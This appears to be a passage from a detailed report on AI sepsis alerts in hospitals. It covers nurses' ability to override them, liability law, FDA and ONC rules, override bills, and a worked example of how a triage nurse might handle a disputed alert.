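National Nurses United (NNU), the largest American nurses' union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses. Twenty-four percent, about 250 nurses, said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed, based on their clinical judgment and scope of practice, were against patients' interests. NNU then asked those nurses whether they could override the algorithm.

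| Answer | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed to override | 17% | 43 |
| Not allowed | 31% | 78 |
| Needed permission from a physician or supervisor | 34% | 85 |
| Other or no answer given | 18% | 45 |

Taken at face value, the figures mean that about one in six of all the nurses surveyed had seen a prompt they thought was bad for patients and couldn't override on their own. But the questions covered staffing as well as patient care, and any kind of AI, so the figures don't measure how often nurses must obey a sepsis alert. The union also campaigns for a legal right to override and bargains over AI in its contracts. Nurses who have had trouble with software were probably more likely to answer, and even if the sample were random, a group of 250 would have a margin of error of about five or six percentage points.

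"Needed permission" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a nurse must start antibiotics unless a physician tells her not to, which would be alarming. It could equally mean that a physician must cancel orders that only physicians can give, which is how hospitals work without AI.

A later survey by National Nurses United drew more than 2,300 responses in early 2024. In facilities with software that predicts a patient's outcome or risk of complications, 40 percent of nurses said they couldn't change the score to reflect their judgment. But a nurse can disagree with a sepsis score without editing it, and letting her edit it would destroy the record of what the software predicted. *AI is making nurses second-guess their expertise*, a 2026 opinion piece by Nogueira and Gleason, describes the survey as showing that most nurses "can't override the algorithm." The union's figures don't support that,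 since 40 percent isn't most, and being unable to change a score isn't the same as having to act on it.

McKinsey's *The pulse of nurses' perspectives on AI in healthcare delivery*, a larger survey produced with the American Nurses Foundation and without union involvement, found more optimism about AI tools. Its 7,200 respondents also wanted to understand the tools better and have more say in their use. These results don't contradict the union's figures, because attitudes toward AI in general don't show who may override an alert.

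The hospitals and the nurses could both be describing their workplaces accurately, because nurses can be discouraged from overriding an alert even where no rule forbids it. A blood draw may be "recommended" in the written policy but appear in the electronic record as a task to complete, and the charge nurse may ask why it hasn't been done. Under the policy, a nurse may have to call the physician, who may be busy with a cardiac arrest. UC Davis's exception for overrides "blatantly against standards of care" may protect nearly everyone in practice, but a nurse deciding whether to override has to guess what a manager will later consider blatant.

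There may also be no clear rule. Wells and Park (2026) argue in *AI Comes for Nursing* that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without guidance on who is responsible for the tools' errors. Their report draws on focus groups with nurses, but for this claim it cites the union's 2024 survey and the Scientific American article, so it adds little independent evidence.

### Following a wrong alert, dismissing a right one

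If a patient sues for negligence, the court asks whether the nurse did what a reasonably careful nurse would have done in the same situation and, if not, whether that failure caused the injury. Lawyers can use the alert and the hospital's protocol as evidence, but neither is conclusive.

Long before predictive software, courts considered whether nurses were at fault for carrying out an order they doubted or for failing to report a patient's decline. In *Norton v. Argonaut Insurance Company* (Louisiana, 1962), a nurse doubted an order for an infant's heart medicine. She asked two other doctors but not the one who had written the order, then injected the drug when he had meant it to be swallowed, and the baby died. The court found her negligent for going ahead without calling him. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (Illinois, 1965), a young man lost his leg after a doctor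 put it in a cast that was too tight. The court said the jury could find that the nurses should have recognized the failing circulation and told the physician, then gone to the hospital authorities if he did nothing.

Applied to a sepsis alert, *Norton* suggests that following the alert is a poor defense for a nurse who had good reason to think the treatment dangerous. *Darling* suggests that a nurse who sees signs of sepsis can't excuse staying silent by saying that diagnosis is the doctor's job. In both cases, the nurses failed to take a problem to the right person.

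These are inferences, because neither case involved an alert. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reviews the law largely through cases about older kinds of software, because courts had decided so few cases about AI. It is still unclear how a court would judge a nurse's response to a predictive sepsis alert.

Legal scholars have mostly written about physicians. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that current law encourages doctors to stay with standard care whatever the software recommends. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how jurors might react. About 2,000 American adults read a story in which a patient was harmed, with versions that varied whether the AI had recommended standard or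 unusual treatment and whether the doctor had followed its advice. Accepting advice to give standard care lowered a doctor's risk of liability compared with rejecting it, but rejecting advice to give unusual care did not similarly lower the risk.

If jurors see the sepsis pathway as standard care, they may judge a nurse more harshly for dismissing a correct alert than for following a false one. The record would also show the minute she dismissed the alert, while her many correct dismissals would never come before a court.

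Causation is often harder to prove than carelessness. Suppose 10 percent of patients like hers die even with prompt treatment. At Liu's figure of 0.4 percentage points an hour, a three-hour delay would raise that to 11.2 percent. Among 1,000 patients treated late, 112 would die, about 12 of them because of the delay. The chance that the delay caused any one of the 112 deaths is therefore about 11 percent, and courts usually require it to be more likely than not. Some American states let families claim for a lost chance of survival, but Britain's highest court rejected such a claim in *Gregg v. Scott* (2005). A much longer delay would be easier to link to a death, as would a delay in treating shock. An expert can also argue that a particular patient's odds differed from the average.

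The hospital usually pays when an employed nurse is negligent, and it can also be directly liable for a bad protocol or poor training. But a licensing board can discipline the nurse separately, so a hospital's promise not to punish overrides protects the nurse only from discipline by the hospital.

Criminal charges are rare, but many American nurses know of one case that involved an override. In 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, overrode a safeguard on an automated drug cabinet and took out a paralyzing drug instead of a sedative. The patient died, and in 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. Her defenders said that nurses at the hospital routinely overrode the cabinet. Vaught gave a drug without checking its label, which is very different from pausing a treatment and calling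 a physician. Still, the case shows that following common practice may not protect a nurse when that practice departs from the written rule.

The software's developer may be liable too, but it might argue that a competent nurse would have overridden a bad alert. Her failure to do so would then be a superseding cause, meaning an event that breaks the link between the software and the injury. California already bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to CalMatters' *AB 2575*.

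### What federal rules require of the software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats a sepsis alert as a medical device. Its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains which programs are not medical devices. The FDA issued the guidance on January 6 and replaced it with a revised version on January 29.

Software falls outside the definition of a device only if it meets four conditions. It must not analyze medical images or signals such as a heart tracing, and it must work from ordinary medical information. It must support a professional's decision without directing it, and it must let the professional review the basis for its recommendation so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software. The full text, in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), gives an alarm for "a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis" as an example of software that doesn't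 qualify. The FDA's reasons are that such an alarm gives a specific diagnostic output or directive and supports a time-critical decision.

The FDA commissioner presented the January guidance as a cut in unnecessary regulation, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that it isn't a fundamental change. National Law Review notes that the FDA removed most of the language under which time-critical software automatically failed the condition about supporting decisions. But the FDA kept the sepsis example, so the change does little for makers of sepsis alerts.

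The guidance isn't binding, and an alert called a device can be on the market without the FDA having reviewed its accuracy. Some makers have sought review, and the FDA authorized Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore in April 2024. A hospital can ask its vendor whether the FDA has authorized the exact version it runs, and for what use.

The FDA thinks a clinician facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that automation bias increases under such pressure. If so, letting staff judgment prevail, as the hospitals say they do, achieves little unless the nurse also has a few minutes to evaluate the alert.

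Separate rules cover the disclosure of a tool's accuracy, and they are about to weaken. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health records, and hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments. Under a 2024 rule, developers of certified records had to supply information, often called a model card, about the predictive tools they included. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the tool's output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of its training and test data among the required details. Developers also had to give users access to a plain-language version from within the software.

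A new rule, HTI-5, removes these duties and the requirement to manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC published it on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on December 28, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). The old requirements remain in force until then. ONC removed them because developers had reported little engagement from clinical users.

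That may be true, but it is a weak argument for removing the information. Few triage nurses would open a model card during a shift, but a sepsis committee could use one to decide where to set the alert threshold. Hospitals and clinicians objected that the change leaves them to vet AI tools themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), which adds that ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule. From December 28, a hospital that wants these details should require them in its contract with the vendor. Even a full model card wouldn't have included the local accuracy figures a nurse most needs.

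### Laws and contracts that protect an override

Some general protections already exist. Texas bars employers from punishing a nurse who refuses to do something that would violate the nursing board's rules, provided she gives that reason when she refuses. The protection applies whether the instruction began with a person or a computer.

California Assembly's *AB 2575* (2026) would require hospitals to tell staff that anyone providing direct care may override a decision support system if they judge it appropriate for the patient and are acting within their scope of practice. The bill would also forbid retaliation against workers for overriding an output or relying on one, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Health Care Services* (2026). It would stop developers and hospitals from avoiding liability by claiming that a worker's failure to override was a superseding cause.

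The California Nurses Association co-sponsored the bill, and the legislature passed it in 2026. I couldn't confirm whether the governor signed or vetoed it, so a nurse should check before relying on it. Even if it is law, the phrase "within her scope of practice" limits it. She could decline a step she is allowed to judge, but she couldn't declare that a patient has no sepsis.

Senators Markey and Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in October 2025. The bill would require hospitals to allow timely overrides and would prohibit retaliation, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2997 (119th) Bill Overview*. By late August 2026, LegiScan's entry for the bill, *Right to Override Act* (2025), showed no progress beyond introduction. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

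Other states have been legislating on health AI, but their laws do not necessarily settle whether a nurse may override an alert. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counted more than 280 health AI bills in the first half of 2026, of which 29 became law. *Sorry AI, you can't call yourself a nurse* (Nodell, 2026) describes a new Washington law that reserves nursing titles and services for licensed humans. That restriction does not by itself allow a nurse to disregard an alert.

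Union contracts can help earlier, before a hospital introduces a tool. Beebe's contract at UC Davis allowed her to request a formal discussion with management before the hospital introduced a wearable monitor called BioButton, Scientific American reports. She and her colleagues asked how quickly they had to respond to its alerts, and she says leadership had few clear answers. The hospital dropped the device after a pilot of about a year, saying that its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring. The right to discuss a tool doesn't let nurses override it, but it gives them a chance to get the override rule in writing before the tool is in use.

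Professional leaders outside the unions want something similar. Goettl, the nursing chief who saw promise in sepsis alerts, told Hagland he worries about tools that nurses have no part in designing or governing. He also said that any redesign of emergency triage should involve a triage nurse.

### Should a response be mandatory?

The best argument for a mandatory response is that triage nurses seldom find out which of their dismissals were wrong, so experience alone won't correct an overconfident nurse. A fixed rule would also reduce the kind of variation between clinicians seen at the TREWS hospitals. It could help a junior nurse who is nervous about waking a physician, because she wouldn't have to make that decision herself.

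The case against the rule depends on what it requires. In the earlier example, the whole pathway was worth starting only when the chance of sepsis was above about 20 percent. In the alerts studied, the chance was often lower than that, even before a nurse expressed doubt. A rule that forces staff to give the full fluid dose would repeat the order Hart refused. Clinicians also warned in Becker's Hospital Review that nurses who are penalized for overriding AI will rely on it more. The hospital would then lose the independent judgment that might catch the software's mistakes.

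New York has gone further than most places in making sepsis care compulsory. Its hospitals must have protocols for recognizing and treating sepsis, but those protocols must include criteria for excluding patients for whom the treatment is unsuitable.

A hospital can also require staff to assess every flagged patient without requiring them to treat every one. In the SCREEN trial, nurses and physicians had to acknowledge each alert, which is close to such a rule. But assessments take time. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser hospital in Modesto, told Scientific American that he estimates about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, and that evaluating every one takes nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. An assessment rule is therefore easier to defend where alerts are few, as in San Diego, than where the software flags one patient in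 five.

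## What should the nurse do in the minutes after the alert?

The nurse usually has to act within minutes, whoever has the final say. Guidelines and studies support many of the steps below, but nobody has tested them together as a response to a disputed alert. If a hospital's protocol differs from these steps, the protocol takes precedence.

### What the guidelines recommend

In *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the current international guideline for adults, which replaced the 2021 edition, Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) recommend that hospitals screen acutely ill, high-risk patients. For a single screening tool, they prefer scores such as NEWS2, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs, to the quick SOFA, but they say no tool is ideal. In 221,429 ambulance records, NEWS2 flagged 73 percent of septic patients, but only 6.5 percent of the patients it flagged were septic. They leave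 AI screening to future research, so a hospital can't cite the guideline as an endorsement of its AI alert.

The guideline's time limit for starting antibiotics is one hour if sepsis is probable or the patient may be in shock, and three hours if sepsis is only possible and there is no shock.

Prescott and colleagues define sepsis as "possible" when another diagnosis is also likely, and "unlikely" when another diagnosis is more likely or the assessment doesn't fit sepsis. A nurse who doubts an alert could mean either, so she should tell the physician which, because only "possible" sepsis comes with a three-hour limit.

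England's equivalent is *Suspected sepsis in people aged 16 or over* (2025), from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). It doesn't cover patients who are or have recently been pregnant. For patients in hospital with a suspected or confirmed infection, NICE grades the risk of severe illness or death mainly by the NEWS2 score, interpreted alongside the history and examination.

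| NEWS2 score | Review by a clinician | Antibiotics | Repeat the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more (high risk) | Urgently | Within 1 hour | Every 30 minutes |
| 5 or 6 (moderate) | Within 1 hour | Can wait up to 3 hours | Every hour |
| 1 to 4 (low) | Within 1 hour | Can wait up to 6 hours | Every 4 to 6 hours |

Any registered practitioner, including a nurse, can review a low-risk patient. But NICE's *Managing suspected sepsis* leaves the decision to delay antibiotics to someone with at least the skills of a second-year doctor. A single reading that scores 3 points also needs a high-priority review by someone with those skills, even if the total score is low.

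The two guidelines can give different time limits for the same patient. Someone with probable sepsis and a score of 4 should get antibiotics within an hour under the international guideline, but NICE's guideline allows a clinician to wait up to six hours.

Neither limit has strong evidence behind it. Prescott and colleagues rate their evidence on antibiotic timing as very low certainty. NICE's *Rationale and impact* reports higher rates of death and intensive care among patients with suspected sepsis and a score of 5 or more, but the committee also relied on its own experience to set the risk bands. NICE is updating its advice on procalcitonin, a blood marker of bacterial infection, but its June consultation draft, *Suspected sepsis in people aged 16 or over* (2026), keeps the criteria for high risk. Prescott and colleagues suggest deciding whether to start antibiotics without a procalcitonin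 test, so a nurse shouldn't expect the test to settle a disagreement.

### From the alert to a decision

Neither guideline gives a procedure for a nurse who disagrees with an alert. The order of these steps and some of the steps themselves are inferences.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. Look for danger signs, and escalate at once if there are any | Guidelines |
| 2. Repeat all the vital signs | Guidelines |
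| 3. Find what triggered the alert and check the data | Studies of false alerts |
| 4. Ask about infection, weak immunity and drugs that hide signs | Guidelines, plus general knowledge of drugs |
| 5. Do the low-risk steps without waiting for a decision on antibiotics and fluids | Inference from the harms and benefits |
| 6. Ask a prescriber for a decision by a stated time | Inference from the guidelines' time limits |
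| 7. Record the reasoning and set a time to reassess | Guidelines for reassessment, inference for the note |

NICE's fullest list of danger signs is for patients outside hospital, but most of the readings on it score 3 points on NEWS2, so they matter at triage too:

- systolic blood pressure of 90 or less, or more than 40 below the patient's normal
- 25 or more breaths a minute
- a pulse above 130
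- new confusion or another new change in mental state
- a new need for a lot of oxygen
- mottled, ashen or blue skin, or a rash that doesn't fade under pressure
- no urine for 18 hours

None of these proves sepsis, but a patient with any of them needs a physician immediately, whatever the cause, so the nurse can call without first deciding whether the alert is right.

If there are no danger signs, the nurse repeats the temperature, pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and mental state. She should count the breaths, since staff often skip this, and ask someone who knows the patient whether the patient is behaving as usual. NICE warns that many reassuring readings can mislead. Older patients and people having cancer treatment may have sepsis without a fever. Beta-blockers can keep the pulse down, and an older patient may develop an irregular heartbeat instead of a fast one. A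 normal blood pressure doesn't rule out sepsis in a young person. Difficulty getting an oxygen reading can be a sign of shock, and some monitors overestimate oxygen levels in people with dark skin.

The third step is to find out which data triggered the alert. Sears, Coughlin and colleagues (2024), in *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*, reviewed alerts in a children's intensive care unit in Michigan. One child's chart showed a heart rate of 531. The child was wearing a vest that shakes the chest to loosen mucus, and a respiratory therapist had confirmed the monitor's reading without noticing the error. Routine care such as breathing treatments and suctioning set off 12 to 15 percent of the unit's alerts. At triage, the equivalent might be a pulse taken just after the patient climbed out of a car. Correcting a bad value removes one reason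 for concern, but the nurse still has to look at the others.

The nurse then asks about cough, pain when urinating, wounds, shivering, catheters and any surgery in the past six weeks. NICE also advises asking whether the patient has recently seen a doctor for the same symptoms. Acetaminophen can hide a fever for several hours, and steroids can blunt one.

NICE says to suspect neutropenic sepsis in anyone who becomes unwell within 30 days of drug treatment for cancer. That advice would have applied to Beebe's patient with leukemia if he had become unwell soon after chemotherapy, even if his leukemia also explained the alert.

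The nurse can repeat vital signs on her own authority, and in many hospitals standing orders also let her draw a lactate or cultures. Prescott and colleagues support both tests when sepsis is possible. If antibiotics look likely, cultures should be drawn first unless that would delay treatment. In a study of 325 patients with low blood pressure or high lactate from sepsis, 31 percent of cultures drawn before antibiotics were positive, compared with 19 percent of those drawn about an hour afterwards.

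Antibiotics and large volumes of fluid can do more harm if the nurse is right, so they need a prescriber's decision about this patient. NICE recommends giving fluid 250 milliliters at a time, reassessing the patient after each portion, and seeking senior advice if the patient hasn't improved enough after a liter. Someone in Hart's position could propose this to the prescriber as a compromise between the full dose and none.

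A request for a decision needs a deadline because a busy physician may not get to it. For a patient without danger signs, an hour from the alert is reasonable, since NICE recommends reviewing low-risk and moderate-risk patients within an hour. The nurse should also know whom to call if nobody has come by then.

### One patient, two rechecks

Suppose that Mrs. Doyle, who is 67, comes in with a broken wrist. At 1:50 her pulse is 112, her breathing rate 22, her systolic blood pressure 138 and her temperature 37.4°C (99.3°F). Her NEWS2 score is 4. The sepsis alert fires at 2:10, just after a blood test shows a raised white cell count of 14. The nurse finds no danger signs, gives pain relief and calls the physician at 2:20:

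> "This is the triage nurse calling about Mrs. Doyle in bay 4. She triggered a sepsis alert at 2:10. I've examined her and I think sepsis is unlikely. She has a broken wrist, and pain could explain her pulse of 112 and breathing rate of 22. I'm less sure that it explains her white count of 14. She says she's had no symptoms of infection, and she's thinking clearly. I've given pain relief but no antibiotics or fluids. Can you see her by 3:00 and decide whether she needs cultures and a lactate? I'll repeat her vital signs at 2:40 and call you straight away if they're worse."

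The nurse mentions the white count even though it weakens her case, because the physician needs to know it. She also says what she hasn't done, so the physician won't assume the sepsis pathway has started.

If pain is the cause, her pulse and breathing should settle as the pain does. In the first version of the case, they do. At 2:40 her pulse is 86, her breathing rate is 16 and her score is 0. Her daughter saw her trip over the dog and says she had been well all week. The physician examines her and agrees that sepsis is unlikely. The nurse writes:

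> "2:58 p.m. Sepsis alert at 2:10 after white count of 14, with pulse 112 and breathing 22 at triage. I suspected pain from the wrist fracture. At 2:40, after pain relief: pulse 86, breathing 16, BP 142/80, temp 37.2°C, oxygen 97% on air, fully alert. No cough, urinary symptoms, wounds or chills. No recent chemotherapy, steroids or beta-blockers. Daughter says she is her usual self. Dr. Haines saw her at 2:55 and thinks sepsis unlikely. No cultures or antibiotics for now. I will repeat vital signs at 3:40 and before discharge, and call Dr. Haines if the patient is confused or has breathing over 20, pulse over 100 or systolic under 110."

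In the note, the nurse records the findings and what would change the plan, so a colleague who takes over at 3:30 knows what to look for. The nurse doesn't describe the alert as false, because nobody can be sure of that yet.

In the second version, Mrs. Doyle's pain has eased by 2:40, but her pulse is 114, her breathing rate is 26 and her systolic pressure has dropped to 104. She asks twice where she is. Her temperature is still 37.3°C. Her daughter says that she has barely eaten for two days, keeps going to the bathroom and fell because she was dizzy. Her NEWS2 score is now 9. Her old records show a usual systolic pressure of about 150, so even 104 is a danger sign for her. The nurse calls again:

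> "Mrs. Doyle is worse. Her score has gone from 4 to 9, she's newly confused, and her systolic is 104 when it's usually 150. I don't think pain explains this any more. I need you at the bedside now."

This recheck supports the alert but doesn't confirm sepsis, because she could instead be bleeding internally from the fall. A strong painkiller might explain the confusion, but it would tend to slow her breathing, not speed it up. The physician has to consider these possibilities while the team draws cultures and a lactate. Because she may be in septic shock, both guidelines call for antibiotics within an hour.

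At 2:10 both versions of Mrs. Doyle had the same readings, and a score of 4 would have allowed four hours or more before the next check. That's too long for a patient with a disputed alert. A first recheck within 30 minutes is safer, especially as Filbin and colleagues found that blood pressure can fall to dangerous levels within about 40 minutes of triage. The nurse also shouldn't rely on the software to remind her, because her answer may have muted it. In the Michigan unit, a negative screen muted it for six hours.

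### If the physician or charge nurse disagrees

If a physician wants to treat a patient who the nurse thinks isn't septic, the nurse can ask which finding worries the physician and mention anything the physician may not have seen. If the physician still wants antibiotics and the nurse's only objection is that they are unnecessary, the decision is the physician's. The nurse can ask when the order will be reviewed, so that one dose doesn't turn into a week of treatment by default.

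An order the nurse thinks is dangerous is different, and she should name the danger, not just say she is uncomfortable. A nurse in Hart's position might say: "I'm not refusing to treat her. Her kidneys don't work, and I'm worried two liters will end up in her lungs. I need the physician to see her before I start it." If a charge nurse is insisting on the order, the quickest solution is to call the prescriber together while someone does the steps nobody disputes.

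If the nurse becomes worried after a recheck but the physician isn't, she should go to a more senior physician or the rapid response team and tell the first physician that she is doing so. If a high-risk patient doesn't respond within an hour of treatment, NICE requires a senior decision maker to attend in person, and the patient must be referred to or discussed with critical care.

### Who gets the alert first

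Hospitals send alerts to different people, which affects how a disagreement reaches a physician. At UC San Diego, the alert goes to the bedside nurse, who decides whether to message the physician. The physician sees only a small blue cross in the record. In *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?* (Brooks, 2024), Gabriel Wardi, an emergency physician who helped study the tool, says nurses were chosen partly because each has at most four patients, while a physician may have more than a dozen. He says of an alert, "It doesn't mean you start treatment, but you at least consider it." The advantage of alerting the nurse is that the first person to judge the alert can examine the patient. But if the nurse is wrong, the blue cross may be all that prompts anyone else to reconsider.

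At Duke University Hospital, a second nurse reviews alerts from the Sepsis Watch software before the emergency department acts on them. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the system, which went live in November 2018. A rapid response nurse elsewhere in the hospital monitors every emergency patient on a tablet, where a black card means the patient meets the sepsis criteria and a red card means high risk. The nurse reads the chart of each patient with a black or red card and phones the attending physician, who must confirm sepsis before the patient moves to the treatment list. The nurse then tracks whether the emergency staff complete each step on time. An early version let nurses "snooze" a patient for 12 hours, but the designers removed that option so that every patient stayed visible.

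For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu (2020) interviewed eight of these nurses and seven emergency physicians, four of whom had helped develop the program. The physicians found a call harder to ignore than a pop-up, but some resented the interruption, particularly when they had already ordered cultures. The nurses learned to group several patients into one call, avoid shift changes and mention something from the chart to show they had read it. Reaching a physician in the middle of a resuscitation could still take an hour or two. After the interviews, the hospital stopped requiring calls about patients for whom physicians had clearly ruled out sepsis or begun treatment.

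One remote nurse didn't argue when a physician said a patient wasn't septic, explaining, "I'm looking at a computer screen. I don't actually see the patients themselves." That's a good reason for a remote nurse to defer, but not for a triage nurse who has just examined the patient. At Duke, however, the remote nurse's call to the physician can bypass the triage nurse. An early triage note is the best way to get her observations into that conversation, because one remote nurse told Sandhu that she looked most closely at the notes emergency staff had written.

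A huddle brings the disagreeing parties to the bedside. In the Michigan unit, the child's nurse must answer seven questions after an alert. If the score is at least 4 out of 10, the medical provider joins the nurse at the bedside for a huddle, along with a respiratory therapist if needed. A nurse who answers "extremely concerned" to one question scores 4 points, enough to trigger a huddle. The other six questions are worth a point each, so four findings can also trigger one even if the nurse isn't worried. In three months, 895 alerts led to 503 completed screens and 40 huddles. Sears and colleagues report that 73 percent of the nurses who answered a survey felt the huddle addressed their concerns. Among the physicians and nurse practitioners who responded, 82 percent said the huddle usually came after the team had already recognized sepsis, but 44 percent said it changed the child's care.

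Prescott and colleagues suggest that hospitals use huddles, but they rate the evidence as low-certainty because some studies found fewer deaths or faster antibiotics and others found no difference. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* reports that the average time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes after two pediatric emergency departments introduced an alert with a huddle. This was a before-and-after comparison, and the drop was borderline statistically significant.

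These studies don't show which route works best, because they cover different patients and none compares the routes directly. A huddle looks the most promising for a real disagreement, since the nurse can describe what she has seen and someone with the authority to decide can examine the patient. Calling one for every alert would be wasteful, so a sensible arrangement is for the bedside nurse to screen alerts and call a huddle when she and the physician disagree or she isn't sure.

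### When no alert fires

A nurse who suspects sepsis should follow the same steps even if the software gives no alert. At the two Houston emergency departments that Ostermayer and colleagues studied, Epic's version 1 gave no alert in 3,180 of the 5,433 visits with sepsis (59%). One of the Duke physicians recalled at least two patients who went to intensive care without a call from Sepsis Watch.

If a physician says the patient can't be very sick because there was no alert, the nurse can point to the vital signs and what the family has noticed. Many huddle protocols let a bedside clinician call the team without an alert, and nurses should find out in advance whether theirs does.
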